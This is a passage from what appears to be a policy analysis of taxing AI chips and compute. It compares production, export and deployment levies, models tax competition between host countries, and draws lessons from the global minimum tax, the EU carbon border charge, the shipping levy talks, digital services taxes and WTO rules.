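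Better policing would help most with an export tax, where the main problem is fraud. It would do little for a tax on data centres, because a company that builds one in Malaysia, or rents computing power there, breaks no law. A production tax is the only one of these taxes that a company can't escape by moving its data centre, because chips in Malaysia and Virginia would have been taxed equally when they were made. An American production tax would lose much of that advantage if the Constitution required it to exempt exports.

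## Coordination between governments: lessons from comparable agreements

A tax on chip production would need two or three governments to agree, while a tax on data centres would eventually need dozens. American consent matters most for either tax, because Nvidia is American and roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But the US government has fought hardest against recent international taxes on shipping emissions and digital services.

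### Which governments each levy needs

| Point of levy | Governments that would have to agree | What happens if one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Taiwan, the United States and South Korea | Without Taiwan, a tax on foundries misses most AI chips. Without the others, some orders move to Samsung or to TSMC's plants in Arizona |
| Export | Taiwan, and other countries that ship chips or servers | Exporters route untaxed chips through the country that refused |
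| Deployment | Every country that can attract large data centres | Developers build there |

Taiwan and the United States could each tax most new AI chips, so an agreement would have to stop both governments from taxing the same chip in full. Governments usually do this with a tax credit. If Taiwan charged $1,000 per chip and the United States charged $4,000, Nvidia could subtract the Taiwanese tax and owe the US Treasury $3,000.

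A Taiwanese export tax would cover almost as much as a production tax, since most of the chips go abroad. The United States probably couldn't adopt one, because its Constitution bans export taxes. Chips made in Arizona for a data centre in Ireland would then escape the tax, though this gap is small for now.

An agreement on deployment could start with the United States alone and still cover most of today's compute. But its coverage could shrink quickly, because so much of the world's compute is less than a year old. The EU, Britain, Japan, the Gulf states and Malaysia would have to join before long.

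### Why hosts would undercut each other

Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to seek out the country that taxes them least. Suppose two countries each host 100 units of compute and charge 10 per unit, so each collects 1,000. One cuts its rate to 9 and draws 60 units from the other. It now collects $160 \times 9 = 1{,}440$, and the other collects $40 \times 10 = 400$.

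The second country can win its compute back by matching the cut, but then each collects only 900 and either can gain by cutting again. If 60 units always move to the cheaper country, cutting a shared rate of $t$ by 1 pays when

$$160\,(t-1) > 100\,t,$$

which is true for any rate above about 2.7. If the countries use whole numbers, they stop at 2, and each collects 200 instead of 1,000.

Real data centres probably wouldn't move this readily. Cutting a $4,000 tax on the example's $40,000 chip by a tenth saves the owner $400, about as much as they lose if a grid connection arrives two weeks late. But the first cut in the example raises revenue for the government that makes it if as few as 12 units move, and estimates of how much taxes affect location vary too widely to rule that out.

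Countries that host little compute have the most to gain from a deep tax cut. If a country with 100 units of compute halves its rate from 10 to 5, it has to attract another 100 units to break even, while a country with 10 units has to attract only 10 more. An agreement among the largest hosts would therefore leave out the countries with the strongest incentive to cut their rates.

A minimum rate of 10 would rule out the cut. Even a minimum of 5 would leave each country with 500, which is much better than 200.

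A top-up tax can have the same effect when one country refuses to sign. Suppose one country charges 10 per unit, the other charges 9, and all the companies are based in the first. The first country collects the missing 1 on every unit they run in the second. The companies pay 10 in either country, so they don't move their computing. The low-tax country collects 900 and gives up 100 to its neighbour, so it would do better to charge 10 itself.

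The effect of a border adjustment depends on where the customers are. Suppose 50 of the 60 units that would have moved serve residents of the high-tax country, which charges them 1 per unit on computing they buy from abroad. Those 50 units stay, and the 10 that serve foreigners leave. The low-tax country collects $110 \times 9 = 990$, slightly less than before its cut. If 20 of the units served foreigners, it would collect 1,080, so the cut would still raise its revenue.

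| What the countries do | Low-tax country collects | Other country collects |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One cuts to 9 and 60 units move | 1,440 | 400 |
| Both charge 9 | 900 | 900 |
| One charges 9, and the other collects a top-up | 900 | 1,100 |
| One charges 9, the other has a border adjustment, and 10 units move | 990 | 900 |

### The global minimum tax on profits

Governments already have a top-up tax like this for company profits. The 15% global minimum tax, often called Pillar Two, applies to multinational groups with revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary pays 12% in one country, its parent company owes the other 3%, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The subsidiary's country can keep that money by charging the 3% first.

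Low-tax countries have mostly chosen to keep the revenue from the top-up tax. Ireland expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, quotes the head of Guernsey's treasury as saying that fewer than 10% of multinationals are leaving because of the increase.

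The economic model in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) had suggested that a rate near 15% would reduce havens' revenue, because companies would have less reason to shift profits there, and that other countries would gain more than the havens lost. It may take several years to find out whether the havens' windfalls last.

The OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that organised the global minimum tax, has studied the tax's first year. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Those above it paid higher effective tax rates, and there was little evidence that they invested less or cut jobs. The OECD estimates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to a news story carried by WDEZ, an American radio station.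 These results are encouraging for a minimum compute tax, but companies near the threshold are far smaller than Microsoft, and a year gives companies little time to move factories.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025 and threatened countries that collected top-up taxes from American companies. A year later, the OECD's 147-member tax forum adopted a compromise. It exempts groups with an American parent from the two rules that let other countries tax profits a group earns elsewhere, on the ground that US law already taxes those profits enough (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). American groups still owe any top-up tax that a host country charges on profits earned there (EY, 2026).

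The exemption protects Ireland's revenue but gives the country less reason to collect the top-up tax. If Ireland stopped topping up the tax on an American company's Irish profits, no third country could collect the difference, although the United States might tax some of it. A compute agreement with the same exemption would be weak because American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* argues that the global system was probably unnecessary. It points out that tax rates rose most for companies whose own countries had adopted a top-up rule, which any country could have done alone. This argument is only partly convincing for profits, since a country that acts alone gives its companies a reason to move their headquarters. It is stronger for compute, because the United States could top up the tax on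 American-owned data centres in Malaysia without anyone's agreement, and Amazon is unlikely to move its headquarters there to avoid a 10% tax on chips.

Governments can also undo a minimum tax by returning the money as subsidies. In *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) studied 223 tax systems and found that countries have applied the minimum very unevenly. They also examined how governments have redesigned their tax incentives. In the two-country example, a government could charge 10 and return 1 as an electricity subsidy, which would attract as much compute as a rate of 9. A compute agreement would have to count such subsidies, including sales-tax exemptions like Virginia's.

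### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU began charging for carbon emissions without waiting for an agreement between governments. Its factories pay for their emissions, and its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the emissions from making those goods abroad. Importers can subtract any carbon price the producer has already paid.

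Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 a tonne. Once the EU's border charge applies in full, the importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the exporting country has a carbon price of €30, the importer owes €100. The exporting country could raise its own price to €80 and keep the whole €160, and the steel would cost Europeans the same.

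The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but importers only start buying the certificates in 2027, so there is little revenue to judge it by. It will start very low and rise until 2034, as the EU phases out free emission permits for its own factories. Probably partly because of the charge, Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. India has objected that the charge is unfair to developing countries.

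A compute tax could work the same way. If the United States charged $1,000 a year per chip and Malaysia charged $600, an American company that rented a chip in Malaysia would owe the US Treasury $400. Malaysia could then raise its tax to $1,000 without losing that customer. This would work best for a country that buys a lot of computing, because the incentive to match its rate covers only what its residents buy.

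Measuring the computing used to produce an import would be harder than weighing steel. A company that rents whole chips knows how many it rents and for how long, but one that buys answers by the token may not know which country they came from. The provider can also move the work between countries from one second to the next. The EU uses default values when a foreign factory doesn't report its emissions. A tax office could similarly assume that a fixed percentage of the token price was for untaxed compute, and let providers prove that they had paid tax elsewhere.

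### The shipping levy

In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, agreed on what would have been the first global carbon price for any industry. Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on emissions, but emerging economies and oil producers objected. The members settled on a credit-trading scheme, according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. The United States had already left the talks, and 63 states voted for the compromise.

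The scheme set two levels of targets for the emissions from ships' fuel between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far it fell short. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

The IMO still had to adopt the rules formally. Before it met in October 2025, the United States threatened trade and port restrictions and other penalties against countries that supported the rules (Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*). The members voted to postpone the decision for a year. In May 2026, 55 countries spoke for the scheme, while 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*.

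The latest International Maritime Organization (IMO) talks on a carbon price for shipping ended on 4 December 2026 without a deal. The earliest start is now 2029, and more talks are planned for April 2027 (MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026)). Most countries still backed the original design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but a few blocked it.

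Negotiators approved a weaker text as the basis for the next talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new text would replace the two levels of targets with one, at least at first, and let companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Companies might even profit from those investments. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small islands would probably be the last to benefit, since companies would choose projects with good returns.

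The United States registers only a small share of the world's ships, yet it helped delay the shipping scheme twice. It would have far more influence over a compute tax. Revenue promised to poorer countries could also be at risk, because the fund in the shipping talks came under pressure as soon as negotiators needed a concession.

A global charge on shipping emissions has industry support, which a compute tax currently lacks. The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade body, wants a single global charge to replace national and regional ones, so that shipping companies don't pay several times for the same emissions (Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026)). Hyperscalers might want a single global compute tax if a dozen countries each had their own, but they have little reason to while hardly any country has one.

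### Digital services taxes

Several countries taxed technology companies themselves rather than wait for a global deal. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on large companies' revenue from online advertising and marketplaces, and Britain followed in 2020 with a 2% tax on search engines, social media and marketplaces. Only companies with very large worldwide revenue pay, and most of them are American. The British tax now raises roughly £800 million a year.

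The United States has answered digital taxes with threats under Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. In 2020 it announced 25% duties on $1.3 billion of French goods, then suspended them. Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. That August, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and to limit exports of American chips to them.

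The last threat is the most worrying for anyone who wants to tax data centres. A country can cope with a tariff on its wine more easily than with losing access to Nvidia's chips, because it can't host much AI without them. A compute tax in Ireland or Malaysia would fall mainly on American companies, even if the law didn't mention nationality. A flat charge on every AI chip would be easier to defend than one with a revenue threshold that spared local companies. The US government would also find it awkward to retaliate against a tax that it charged at home.

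The OECD planned to replace these national taxes with a treaty, but that work has stalled, as Jose (2026) notes in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*. In October 2026, the countries in the OECD's tax forum asked it for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
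| 15% minimum tax on profits | In force in many countries, with American groups exempt from two of its rules | €79–109 billion in the first year |
| EU carbon border charge | Applies to imports since January 2026 | No certificates sold yet |
| Shipping carbon price | Postponed for a second time | Nothing before 2029 |
| Digital services taxes | National taxes, with no treaty to replace them | Revenue for some countries, while Canada gave up its tax under US pressure |

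### What trade rules allow

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict some versions of a compute tax much more than others, and they restrict import tariffs the most. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which members widened in 2015, participants promised to charge no customs duty on chips, computers and much of the equipment that makes chips. The United States, the EU, China, Taiwan and South Korea all belong to it. Because they wrote the zero rate into their general WTO commitments, it applies to imports from every WTO member.

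A 10% tariff on AI chips would therefore break the promise, but a 10% excise on every AI chip sold in the country would not. WTO rules allow customs officers to collect an excise at the border if imported goods are taxed no more than similar domestic ones. Lawmakers would have to define "AI chip" carefully, because other WTO members could complain if the threshold covered Nvidia's chips but not those of a local designer.

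Export taxes are mostly legal under WTO rules, and the Information Technology Agreement doesn't cover them. But members generally have to treat all destinations alike. Taiwan could tax every chip it exports, while a tax only on chips exported to China would need a special justification, such as national security.

The United States justifies its own chip tariff on security grounds. A WTO panel rejected the same defence of US steel tariffs in 2022, and the United States appealed. The appeal blocked the ruling because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. India also appealed after panels ruled in 2023 that its duties on phones and other electronics broke its commitments. A country that put a tariff on AI chips would probably have more to fear from retaliation than from a WTO ruling.

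Computing delivered over the internet fell under a different promise. From 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". The promise lapsed in March 2026, when the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030 and Brazil and Turkey wanted a two-year extension. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which gives the American government's account, blames Brazil and Turkey. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a General Council meeting in October also produced no decision on the promise.

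Members never settled what the promise covered. Jose describes a narrow reading, which exempted only the signal from duty, and a broad one, which also exempted the content. Under the narrow reading, a country could have charged duty on a downloaded film, or presumably on a chatbot's answer. The promise was at most politically binding, since members couldn't enforce it through the WTO's dispute system.

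Many governments have since renewed the ban among themselves, using the broad reading. Since 8 May 2026, a group of 23 members, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and Taiwan, has pledged not to charge one another such duties (Third World Network). A separate e-commerce agreement with the same ban has 67 participants. It covers roughly 70% of world trade, according to PwC (2026), which counted 66 participants at the time. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that other members have blocked it from becoming an official WTO agreement.

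These pledges would rule out a customs duty on tokens from abroad, but such a duty would be a poor design anyway, because customs officers would have to identify the product, value it and decide when and from where it had entered the country. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a tariff category for software downloads, and it set the duty at zero. An ordinary tax on customers' purchases of AI services avoids the problem if the rate is the same for domestic and foreign providers. A withholding tax on computing rented abroad also avoids it, as long as the tax only matches what domestic data centres pay.

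### Sharing the revenue

If TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan that runs in Malaysia and serves users in India, Taiwan collects all the revenue from a $4,000 production tax, while Malaysia collects all the revenue from a tax on installed chips. India collects revenue only if it taxes what its residents buy. The workers AI displaces may also be in India, and a production or deployment tax elsewhere would do nothing to help them.

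Nobody appears to have published a detailed formula for dividing a compute tax between countries. The funds American politicians have proposed are national. Faivre and Cen list a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to start an American wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, and a plan by Senator Mark Kelly for technology companies to pay into a fund that supports workers and infrastructure. IPS Journal suggests that AI revenue could also help poorer countries, which have to educate and employ large young populations with little tax revenue, but it doesn't explain how the money would reach them.

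A formula in the OECD's stalled treaty could be adapted. It would let the countries where customers live tax a quarter of the profit that a very large company earns above 10% of its revenue. If a company had $100 billion in revenue and $50 billion in profit, its profit above that threshold would be $40 billion, and these countries could tax $10 billion of it. A country with 5% of the company's sales could tax $500 million, and would collect $100 million at a 20% rate.

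This formula would work for Nvidia, whose profits are unusually high, but it wouldn't reach OpenAI or xAI while they lose money. A compute tax could use the same idea by reserving a fixed share of the receipts for user countries and dividing it in proportion to their spending on AI. AI companies know roughly where their paying customers are, though free users and users of open models would be harder to locate.

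Any split of the revenue has to leave each government better off than it would be on its own. Hosts could share some of their revenue and still gain. In the two-country example, each host collects 200 under competition and 1,000 under a minimum rate. If each then paid a quarter of that 1,000 into a fund for other countries, it would still keep 750. Taiwan would want a much larger share of a production tax, because it can collect one without help and would bear the risk if orders moved elsewhere. The United States is in a similar position through Nvidia.

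User countries have less to bargain with. They can threaten to tax AI services themselves, and an agreed share of the revenue might persuade them not to, much as the OECD hoped its treaty would replace digital services taxes. Governments that wanted to protect the poorest countries' share could have the tax paid straight into an international fund. Members would then have to vote to take the money away, though the shipping talks suggest that some would still try.

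### Could a levy work without China?

A moderate levy could probably work without China, at least for several years. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, so a tax on everyone else would miss little revenue. Chinese foundries make about 2% of new AI compute, and their share would rise to only about 2.3% even if a 10% tax cut purchases of all other chips by 13%.

Moving data centres to China would also be a poor way to avoid the tax. American export rules limit which chips can go there, and many companies wouldn't want their models or customers' data in China. Chinese AI companies would gain some advantage in other countries, because they could serve customers from untaxed chips at home. If compute is half the cost of an AI service and the tax raises the price of compute by 10%, their foreign rivals' costs rise by 5%. A country could remove that advantage in its own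 market by taxing its residents' purchases of AI, but not elsewhere.

China matters much more if the aim is to slow AI down, because each year of a high tax in other countries would give Chinese companies more time to catch up. American politicians who already worry that a tax would send development abroad would be unlikely to accept this. A high tax would require either China to join the agreement or very effective limits on its access to chips and chipmaking machines.

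China could join such an agreement. It backed the shipping scheme, and it defended the e-commerce agreement when the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned its status at the WTO (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)). But China wants its companies to buy more domestic chips, which a tax on those chips would discourage. Other governments would also struggle to check how many chips Chinese foundries had made, or whether the state had quietly refunded the tax.

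An American refusal to take part would weaken the tax much more than a Chinese one. If every country except the United States taxed data centres, the tax would miss most of today's AI compute and give companies a reason to build new data centres there.
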